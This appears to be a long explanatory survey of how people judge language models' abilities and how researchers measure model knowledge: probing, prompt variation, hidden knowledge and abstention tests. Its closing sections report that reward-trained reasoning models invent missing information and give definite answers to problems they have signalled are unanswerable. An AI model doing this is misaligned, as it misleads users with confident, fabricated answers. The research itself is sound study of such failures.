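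BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted probability of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT learned from examples that the researchers had chosen for causing changes. However, the researchers saw the same pattern in the survey responses. Some of the predictions also resemble the item response model. A right answer to a basic question about colours hardly affects expectations for a complex chemistry question, whereas a wrong answer lowers them.

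People's expectations of a model determine what they use it for. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, a combination no student would have. A user who sees the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic, and every answer will be right. If the user concludes that the second model is good at all maths and asks it equal numbers of questions on arithmetic and the two kinds of calculus, a third of its answers will be wrong. The second model's answers are therefore less reliable in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

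### Whether better models mislead people more

To find out whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. For each pair of questions, the score depends on the person's revised belief *b* (from 0 to 1) and on whether the model gets the second question right:

score = *b* if the model is right, or α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

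The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1. The constant α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. With those stakes, a person should use the model only when their belief is above α/(1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives a threshold of 99%. The scores for four of the eight models were:

| Model | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% | Threshold of 99% |
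|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 99% it had the worst score, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

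The reversal at 99% is much weaker evidence than it looks. All eight scores at that threshold lie between 0.379 and 0.392. At such a high α, nearly the whole score depends on the questions a model gets wrong, so we can use it to estimate how likely people thought the model was to get those questions right. On the questions each model got wrong, people gave GPT-4 a 62% or 63% chance of being right, on average, and Alpaca about 61%.

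Chance could produce a gap that small. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, and a model's score depends mostly on the pairs where it failed the second question. If GPT-4 failed the second question in 125 pairs, and beliefs about those had a standard deviation of 15 points, its average would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst of the eight scores. Using the same questions for every model removes some of this noise, but some remains because the models failed different questions.

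Another limitation is that BERT simulated the beliefs, and no participant judged GPT-4 or Alpaca on these pairs. BERT predicted how people would revise their estimates after a single answer, but real users see many. The score also does not describe what a cautious person would do. Someone who uses a model only when they are 99% sure it is right would not use one that they think has a 62% chance of being right, so they would avoid the mistakes that the score penalises. Vafa and colleagues report a similar pattern with a different scoring rule, which partly answers this objection, but the sample and the simulated beliefs are still weaknesses. All eight models are also several generations old.

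The individual failures are more convincing. Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked which position each player had after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. People who saw the right answer had raised their estimates of the chance that the other question would be answered correctly, which would be reasonable if a person had given the first answer. A tester should expect failures like this if a model's knowledge has the kind of gaps Gans describes.

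### Expecting one general ability

The item response model can also fail because a language model doesn't have a single ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice when an AI is good at some subjects and bad at others. Their 203 participants each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of the participants then saw the actual scores.

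Participants who never saw the scores thought the AI had beaten them by an average of 3 points out of 12, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Those who did see the scores corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and only slowly after that. When the teammates were accurate, participants at the end still rated the AI about 0.6 points above the person, although the researchers had chosen the two to be about equally good.

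Participants came to think that the AI was better at some topics than others. The item response model fitted their estimates better with a separate ability for each topic than with a single ability. But they expected these abilities to be much more closely correlated in an AI than in a person. This was clearest after the first round with a less accurate AI, when participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. Even after 16 sets, their estimates for individual topics were too close to the AI's overall average.

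However, the researchers chose language models separately for each topic so that the AI's strengths and weaknesses would match those of the human teammates. The experiment therefore did not test whether a single language model's abilities are more closely correlated than a person's. If they are, the participants' expectation was reasonable for a single model but wrong for this system. Their slowness to correct it is still a warning to testers, because the participants saw the scores after every set and a hands-on session provides no such feedback.

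### An experiment where easy mistakes mattered little

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to confirm that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 people in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

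Each participant then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so their best bid was what the tool was worth to them. People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

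This result is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's, although the two appear to conflict. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, which is worth about 2.5 cents on a 50-cent reward. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and their margin of error includes 2.5 cents, running from about 1 cent in the opposite direction to 3 cents in the expected one.

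The bids also responded rather weakly to what participants had seen. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, 20 cents more than one that succeeds five times in ten, yet the bids differed by only 6 cents. The comparison is approximate, since participants had to write their own instructions and might have doubted their skill. If people respond this weakly to the number of failures, a 2.5-cent effect of difficulty could shrink to less than a cent.

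Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people's reliance on a tool depends partly on how clearly they can see where it fails. All the failures in a session were on diagrams of similar complexity, so a participant could learn "it fails on simple ones" as easily as "it fails on complex ones". Someone who learned the first rule should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Because the new diagrams were a mixture, the average bid might hardly change. Participants who saw one answer in the maths experiment had no pattern to learn, so they had to rely on what they knew about people. The researchers propose testing this explanation by making the pattern of failures harder to spot.

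People's beliefs may also have changed more than their willingness to pay. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, failures on easy diagrams lowered ratings more than failures on hard ones. The researchers count this difference as significant, but they used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

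### Whether people learn to predict better

Anthis and colleagues also compared participants by how often they read or watched anything about AI. Among those who rarely or never did, people who had seen five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than people who had seen five failures on hard ones. The researchers found no such difference among those who followed AI more closely. People who have often heard that chatbots fail at simple things may no longer find such failures surprising. But this was an exploratory comparison of small groups, and people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways, so the result doesn't show that experience improves predictions.

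The studies that gave people feedback suggest that it helps up to a point. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came in the first few sets, and after 60 assignments with feedback, nearly half of the people working with "Morgan" still didn't make the best choice. Replacing Morgan with a black box seems to have helped some people, which suggests that part of the problem was the comparison with a person, not a lack of evidence. Kelly and colleagues propose introducing people to an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they start using it, and Dreyfuss and Raux propose simple disclaimers, but neither experiment tested these remedies.

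A tester can check their ability to generalise by writing down, before each new question, how likely they think the model is to get it right. If these predictions are no better than always guessing the model's average accuracy, the tester hasn't learned where the model fails, even if it feels familiar. As with error rates, the tester should check the predictions separately for each topic.

Researchers can also measure difficulty using models instead of humans. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treats a group of language models like a class of students, and works out how hard each question is for models from which of them answer it correctly. An easy question is then one that most models get right, and the item response model has a better chance of using a model's mistakes to predict what else it will get wrong.

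## Systematic ways of measuring which facts a model holds

A few answers are a poor guide to what else a model knows, so researchers ask about thousands of facts in a fixed way. They first controlled the choice of questions, then the wording, and then the random sampling of answers, all of which a chat session leaves to chance. Some methods measure the model's probabilities or internal states instead of using its written answers.

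### Sentences with a gap

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, one of the earliest such tests. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, as "capital" links France to Paris. Each relation has a template, such as "X was born in Y". The researchers filled in the subject, left a gap for the object, and recorded how highly the model ranked the right word within a fixed vocabulary. The scoring needs no human judge, and the test is the same for every model.

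This convenience limited which facts LAMA could test. As *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) explains, LAMA includes only facts whose object is a single token in BERT's vocabulary, which excludes most longer names. BERT's answers could also depend on things other than its knowledge of the fact. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) took sentences that BERT had completed correctly and put a wrong word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A later review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations, and that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording.

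### Searching for better prompts

People wrote LAMA's templates without knowing which wording would work best with the model. Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, point out that a model might fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". They generated alternative prompts automatically, by mining text and paraphrasing, and combined the answers from several prompts. Accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% to 39.6%.

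The first figure was therefore a lower bound on what the models knew. The second is too, since an untried prompt may do better still. For the same reason, one failed question doesn't prove that a model doesn't know a fact.

Searching for prompts can also make the estimate too high. Besides prompts that give away part of the answer, Wu, Khan and colleagues warn of overfitting. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 facts, and each prompt would get 35% right in the long run. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 50 will get about 46% by luck. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of facts and reporting its score on another.

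### Agreement between paraphrases

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether models give the same answer when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. Their test, ParaRel, contains 328 paraphrases for 38 relations. All the models they tried had poor consistency, although it varied widely between relations. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the consistency score uses only relations with a single right answer and that the model must choose from a restricted list, so two different answers can't both be right.

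With *n* wordings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and *UniArk* (2024) defines consistency as the share that agree:

consistency = agreeing pairs / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

If five of ten wordings produce one answer and the other five produce another, 20 of the 45 pairs of wordings agree, so consistency is 44%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 100%, which is why *UniArk* also measures consistency among correct answers.

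### How much wording and format still matter

LAMA, the prompt search and ParaRel are now mostly of historical interest, because they tested models of BERT's generation, which weren't built to answer questions in conversation. More recent measurements differ on how much wording matters. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, but they did find an effect of format. For nearly all the models they tested, the reversal curse disappeared when the model could choose from four options instead of producing the answer.

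Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found larger effects when small models had to choose between two answer words. Each question listed premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. They tested each of five models on 24 versions, which combined three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders for the options. Across the versions with meaningful answer words, Qwen3-4B's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 11 percentage points, while Phi-3.5-mini's stayed between 87% and 92%.

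Most of the variation came from a general lean towards one answer word. A model that must answer YES or NO assigns a probability to each and gives the more likely one. If a wording raises the probability of YES for every question, the model may say YES to all of them, even though it favours YES more strongly when the conclusion is valid. When Villuri and colleagues corrected for the lean with a single number per version, the standard deviation for Qwen3-4B fell to about 2 points.

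The correction didn't help when the answer words were arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one such version, Qwen3-4B almost always favoured the letter for "valid" more strongly on invalid conclusions than on valid ones.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Calderon and colleagues asked open questions about facts and compared averages, while Villuri and colleagues set logic puzzles with two possible answers. At least with capable models, the answer format probably matters more than small changes of phrasing. But a tester can find out whether phrasing matters for a particular fact only by trying different phrasings.

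### One fact, a hundred answers

Suppose a tester asks three models where Oasis played their first gig. The tester uses ten wordings and asks each model each wording ten times, always in a new conversation. The invented numbers below show how many of the ten answers to each wording name the Boardwalk. The rest name the Haçienda, another Manchester club.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
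|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 97 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50 |

Model A has stable knowledge of the fact. Model B can produce it, but only with some wordings. Model C is guessing between two clubs. (It does know something, since a model with no idea would name many different places and almost never hit on the Boardwalk.)

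B and C have the same total and differ only in the spread of their results. If every answer were a coin toss, the number of right answers per wording would have a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The variance is 2.7 for C, about what chance would produce, and 25.8 for B.

Someone who asked a single question in a chat window, using the first wording, would have got the right answer from models A and B and had an even chance of getting it from C. A right answer would have looked the same from all three. With the third wording, B would have seemed not to know the fact.

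The tester needs several wordings and several answers to each. Ten repeats of the first wording would identify C but not distinguish A from B. Asking each wording once would identify A, but B and C would both get about five right.

A hundred answers about Oasis don't show what a model knows about other bands, so a full grid makes sense only for a fact that matters. For a survey of many facts, a smaller grid is enough, such as Calderon and colleagues' four questions with eight answers each. By their standard, of the three, only A would know the fact.

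### Asking with examples only

Even a good set of paraphrases tests both whether the model has the fact and whether it can handle the question. Wu, Khan and colleagues try to test only for the fact by leaving out the question. To test whether a model knows Einstein's year of birth, they give it a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue the list. The examples show what kind of fact to supply and in what form. The method needs many examples, but including a few that the model doesn't know does little harm.

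The researchers compared their lists with ordinary prompts on four open models and scored the answers in two ways. In the open-ended test, the model had to write the right answer within a set number of tokens. In the other test, the researchers checked whether the model assigned the right answer the highest probability among 100 possible answers.

| Prompt | Right in the open test | Right among 100 options |
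|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 45% | 71% |
| Found by automatic search | 32% | 50% |
| List of examples | 61% | 78% |

The lists scored 16 points higher than the human-written prompts in the open test, but only 7 points higher when the models chose among 100 options, where an answer can't take the wrong form. So more than half of the advantage probably came from showing the models what an answer should look like. The scoring made a bigger difference, raising the human-written prompts from 45% in the open test to 71% with 100 options. Guessing can't explain the rise, because a random choice among 100 options is right 1% of the time.

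Some relations remained difficult. For the position a sports player plays, the lists raised accuracy among 100 options from 17% to only 43%.

### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

The 100-option test uses the model's probabilities directly, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), compared this approach with asking the model for its judgement, though they tested knowledge of language rather than facts. For example, to find out whether a model recognises that archers release arrows, one can compare the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", or ask the model which word is more likely to come next. Asking adds a second task, because the model has to report on a sentence instead of just continuing it.

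Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 generation. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case. The less a prompt resembled plain continuation, the less its results correlated with the direct measurement. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Their prompts included no worked examples, and later chat models may well handle such questions better.

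They compare the result to the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Katzir, whom they quote, rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a language model, so its mistakes show a lack of competence. His argument fits a model that answers at once, but it fits less well when the model can write out its reasoning first, because each step then changes the prompt for the next.

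### Knowledge that answers don't show

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, went a step further and asked whether a model's internal states contain facts that even its probabilities don't reveal. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, give every answer a score, and count how often a right one beats a wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

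The score can come from outside or inside the model. Outside scores use only output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The inside score comes from a classifier applied to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. If the inside score ranks answers better than every outside score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

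One test question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The question has two right answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, so pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

| How Gemma 2 9B's answers were scored | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
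| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Classifier on activations | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The researchers asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 such questions, on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it hadn't come up. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5) with the classifier than with the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because asking Llama to check an answer already revealed much of what it knew.

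In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. Excluding questions where the model had produced another form of the right answer lowered this to 7.2%. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures put the chance of success on each try below about 0.3%, so a user who kept asking would almost never see the answer.

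The finding is limited because the experiment used only one wording of each question, to save computing time, while the definition of knowledge covers all wordings. Also, the added answers came from a database and the others came from the model, so a difference in style could in principle help a classifier identify the added answers.

In practice, choosing the sample the classifier scored highest out of the 1,000 raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

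### Supplying the first token

A model can fail to give an answer because it almost never produces the answer's first token. If that token has a 0.05% chance of appearing and the rest would follow it 90% of the time, the whole answer has a 0.045% chance.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this by writing the first token of the right answer into the model's reply and letting the model continue. They used 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and left out answers only one token long. Supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. The share was 40–50% in all the models except three of the weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the token corrected a similar proportion of them.

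Giving a model the correct first token also gives it a hint, since the token rules out every answer that starts differently. The researchers therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and that the model had given equal probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which a hint alone wouldn't explain. Writing out their reasoning also let the models fix most of the errors that the correct first token fixed. The token helped most when the model had already ranked it highly. It fixed about two thirds of errors where it was the model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third where it ranked below the thousandth.

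The method shows which errors are recoverable, but it can't repair them for a user, because the tester must know the answer to supply its first token. Models gained little when they tried different first letters without this help.

### How a classifier reads activations

Researchers usually call a classifier of this kind a "probe", though it asks the model nothing. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. The classifier takes one of these lists, *h*, multiplies each number by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

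P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)))

The curve has the same shape as the item response model's. Training means adjusting the weights and the constant *b* until the probabilities match a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The language model doesn't change. Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on about 2,000 questions that they didn't use in the test. They mostly took questions the model could answer and paired its right answer to each with a wrong one, so that the classifier had to learn what separates the two.

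A classifier can find the right answer even if the model doesn't hold it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers recovered the correct result of a calculation from a model's activations more than 90% of the time, even when the model's own answer was wrong. But the activations contain the numbers in the question, so a classifier might have learned to do the arithmetic itself. This is less of a problem with facts, because a classifier that has never seen the Volvo B58 in training can't supply its maker, though it might still learn that certain kinds of answer are usually right.

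Villuri and colleagues tested several such explanations on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Half of the conclusions were invalid, so it scored 50%. A classifier using the model's activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96 (guessing gives 0.5).

| Possible explanation | Control | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier recognises familiar arguments | Test it on types of argument left out of its training | 0.96 |
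| It notices shared words | Use only the word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.76 |
| It judges how plausible a conclusion sounds | Remove the premises | 0.82 |
| The model's output already contains the information | Use only the difference between its YES and NO scores | 0.89 |

Plausibility explains much, but not all, of the result. When the invalid conclusions kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the classifier scored only 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them.

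The last row matters most for claims about hidden knowledge. The model's output scores distinguished valid from invalid conclusions quite well, but its tendency to answer YES hid this. Correcting for that tendency with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the classifier's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than 0.01. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

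This objection is strong against studies that compare a classifier only with the answers a model gives, but weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, who had already compared theirs with output probabilities. A constant lean towards "True" raises the scores of all the answers to a question without changing their order, so correcting it wouldn't close the 40% gap they found. The tasks also differ, since the logic puzzles include everything the model needs in the prompt, whereas the model has to recall the maker of a bus from training. These two studies don't establish how large the gap is for facts in bigger models.

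Careless marking can also create a signal. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the activations did (0.87 against 0.86). When careful marking replaced a keyword check, these features predicted correctness much better than the activations of the 4-billion-parameter model did. A classifier that uses activations should therefore have to outperform one that uses only the text.

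Even with all these controls, the classifier shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may never use it to choose an answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Gekhman and colleagues mention earlier studies that steered models to correct answers this way, but Villuri and colleagues didn't try it.

### Predicting success from activations

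A classifier can also look for signs that the model is about to fail, without having to find the right answer itself. *No Answer Needed* (2025) does this using activations from before the model has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach worked well on factual questions and less well on school maths.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained classifiers on maths and programming problems, and most had an AUC above 0.7. They also found that a model's activations reflect how hard people find a problem more clearly than how hard the model will find it. However, the classifier trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the one trained on human difficulty. Activations from before the reasoning starts can't reveal everything that happens during it, and more reasoning made prediction harder. When OpenAI's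 open model GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

A classifier has more information to use if it runs after the model has answered. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, predicted correctness on trivia questions from the activations across the whole answer and records of which earlier tokens the model drew on. Their AUC was 0.83 to 0.89 for four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. For the smallest model, though, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than their method from the text of the answers alone (0.90 against 0.87), probably because it had learned many of the facts.

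### Mapping ignorance by popularity

All these methods test facts that someone has already chosen. To predict where a model will fail on others, researchers sort facts by how often people are likely to have written about them. Calderon and colleagues used the number of visits to the Wikipedia page each fact came from, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. For Gemini-3-Pro without written-out reasoning, the results were:

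| | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model encodes | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Share of those it can recall | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Facts it both encodes and recalls | 84% | 60% |

The last row is the product of the other two. The model missed 40% of obscure facts, but facts missing altogether accounted for only about 5 or 6 of those 40 percentage points. The model could complete the rest in their original context but could not reliably answer questions about them. When it could write out its reasoning, its recall of the encoded facts rose to 83% for obscure pages and 96% for popular ones.

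Popularity affects how likely the model is to recall a fact but doesn't determine whether it will recall a particular one, since the model recalled more than half of the obscure facts and missed some of the popular ones. Page visits are also only a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text. Even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a projectionist's log in a presidential archive, so recall probably drops more steeply for facts that obscure.

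A tester can use the same method to measure roughly how a model's knowledge varies within a single subject. They could sort the subject's people or events by page visits, take the same number from each fifth, and ask about each one in the same form. With 40 questions per fifth, a fall in accuracy from 84% to 60% would usually be visible, but a ten-point difference usually would not.

### What closed models allow

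The choice of method often depends on what the developer lets testers see.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Several wordings, several answers each | A chat window, or a programming interface for large numbers |
| Lists of examples without a question | Control over the whole prompt, and ideally a base model |
| Supplying the first token | The ability to write the start of the model's reply |
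| Comparing the probabilities of chosen answers | Probabilities for text that the tester supplies |
| Classifiers on activations | A copy of the model itself |

Developers of closed models can withdraw access they have granted. OpenAI stopped letting users get the probability of any chosen token from one of the GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Calderon and colleagues defined both encoding and knowledge by what a model writes so that they could include models whose weights only the developer can examine. Testing one leading model on all 2,150 facts cost them about $500.

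Outside researchers can't read the activations of leading closed models, so the evidence about those models comes from their answers, while the evidence about internal states comes from small open models. Gemini-3-Pro can complete some facts in context but can't answer questions about them. This resembles the hidden knowledge in the open models, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that the two may partly be the same thing. Researchers could investigate this by running both kinds of test on the same facts in a large open model.

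## Testing whether a model recognises what it does not know

A model's activations may contain signs that an answer is wrong, but a chat user sees only the reply. It would help that user if the reply indicated when the model can't answer. Some tests of this ability use questions that nobody could answer as asked. Others use questions with definite answers and record how the model responds when it doesn't know them.

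A model may be unable to answer a question because the question leaves out necessary information or because the model doesn't know the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first kind, in which a dog owner knows the prescribed dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Veterinary knowledge can't supply that number. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests the second kind by asking, for example, for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, which is 24.8.

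A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on the other. A careful reader could find the fault in the dog question from its wording, without knowing any medicine, but nothing in the wording of the coke question shows whether a particular model has the figure. Questions with false premises fall somewhere between, because a model asked why Einstein turned down his Nobel Prize has to know that he accepted it to spot the error.

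### Why unanswerable questions need answerable twins

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. The test therefore needs answerable questions too, and two measures. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Here are three imaginary models, each given 50 questions of each sort:

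| Model | Abstentions on unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Abstains readily | 45 | 20 | 90% | 69% |
| Abstains selectively | 40 | 2 | 80% | 95% |

Recall alone would put the first model at the top and the third, the most useful, at the bottom.

The answerable questions also have to resemble the unanswerable ones. GPT-3 sorted questions partly by their likeness to the examples of nonsense in its prompt, and a test that pairs strange questions with ordinary ones can't detect that. Kirichenko and colleagues made closely matched pairs from three existing tests of maths and science. They took problems that give some information before the final question, kept the original as the answerable version, and deleted everything except the final question to make the unanswerable one. The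 two versions share a subject and a final question but differ in length, so a model could in principle learn to treat short questions as unanswerable, though this is unlikely without special training on these pairs.

### AbstentionBench

The first question sets of this kind were narrow. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, included one called Known Unknowns. In 2023 Zhangyue Yin and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*) and Alfonso Amayuelas and colleagues (*Knowledge of Knowledge*) published their own sets of unanswerable questions. Researchers often identified abstentions by measuring how similar a reply was to standard expressions of ignorance, but their methods differed, so results were hard to compare.

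AbstentionBench combines 20 such datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and uses one language model to judge every reply. The questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, false premises, events too recent for the training data, matters of opinion, missing background information, and unclear requests. A reply counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know", points out the problem, asks for the missing detail, or answers only the part that can be answered.

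Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall ranged from almost perfect on Known Unknowns, the old BIG-bench task, to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information. Testing only on Known Unknowns would have suggested that these models recognise unanswerable questions very well. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well on average as the 8-billion version. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either. More accurate models tended to abstain more on maths problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

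Precision was generally high, so most of the mistakes were answers to questions the models should have declined.

The researchers then compared two reasoning models, which developers had trained to write out long chains of steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on maths and science, the subjects of much of their training. They often made up the missing information. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstentions stayed level or fell.

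Two pairs of open models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning models in general, and o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. But a separate comparison supports the claim. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a copy from each stage of its training. Abstention improved in most groups of questions during the first two stages, which use example replies and then pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. It fell in the last stage, which rewards the model when a program finds its answer correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to give definite answers even to questions that have none.

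A system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain partly fixed this. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without losing much precision. A tester who gives no such instruction therefore learns how the model behaves by default, which matters to most users, but not how well it can recognise a faulty question when told to look for one.

The judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample of replies. That is good enough to tell near-perfect recall from near-zero recall, but small differences between models could come from marking errors.

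### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt in their written steps but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used maths problems made unanswerable by deleting or blurring information, adding impossible conditions, or similar changes. In one problem, the task was to evaluate an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved.

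Even so, abstention rates ranged from 17% to 54%. In some failures, the model made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge it used to calculate the savings on an appliance. In the rest, it reworked the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that information seemed to be missing.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the fault by interrupting their reasoning at several points and asking for an immediate answer. The models correctly said "I don't know" at one or more of these points on over half of the problems where they had run out of space, and on a notable share of those where they had invented an answer. Because a long chain of reasoning offers many chances to say "I don't know" by luck, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Most of the explanations were right, but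 asking for one tells the model that something is wrong with the problem.

Liu and colleagues' other evidence avoids both difficulties. They trained classifiers on activations from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the classifiers could tell the two apart on new problems with over 80% accuracy for most of the models. Liu and colleagues used this result to build a system that monitors the activations and encourages the model to abstain when they suggest a problem is unanswerable.

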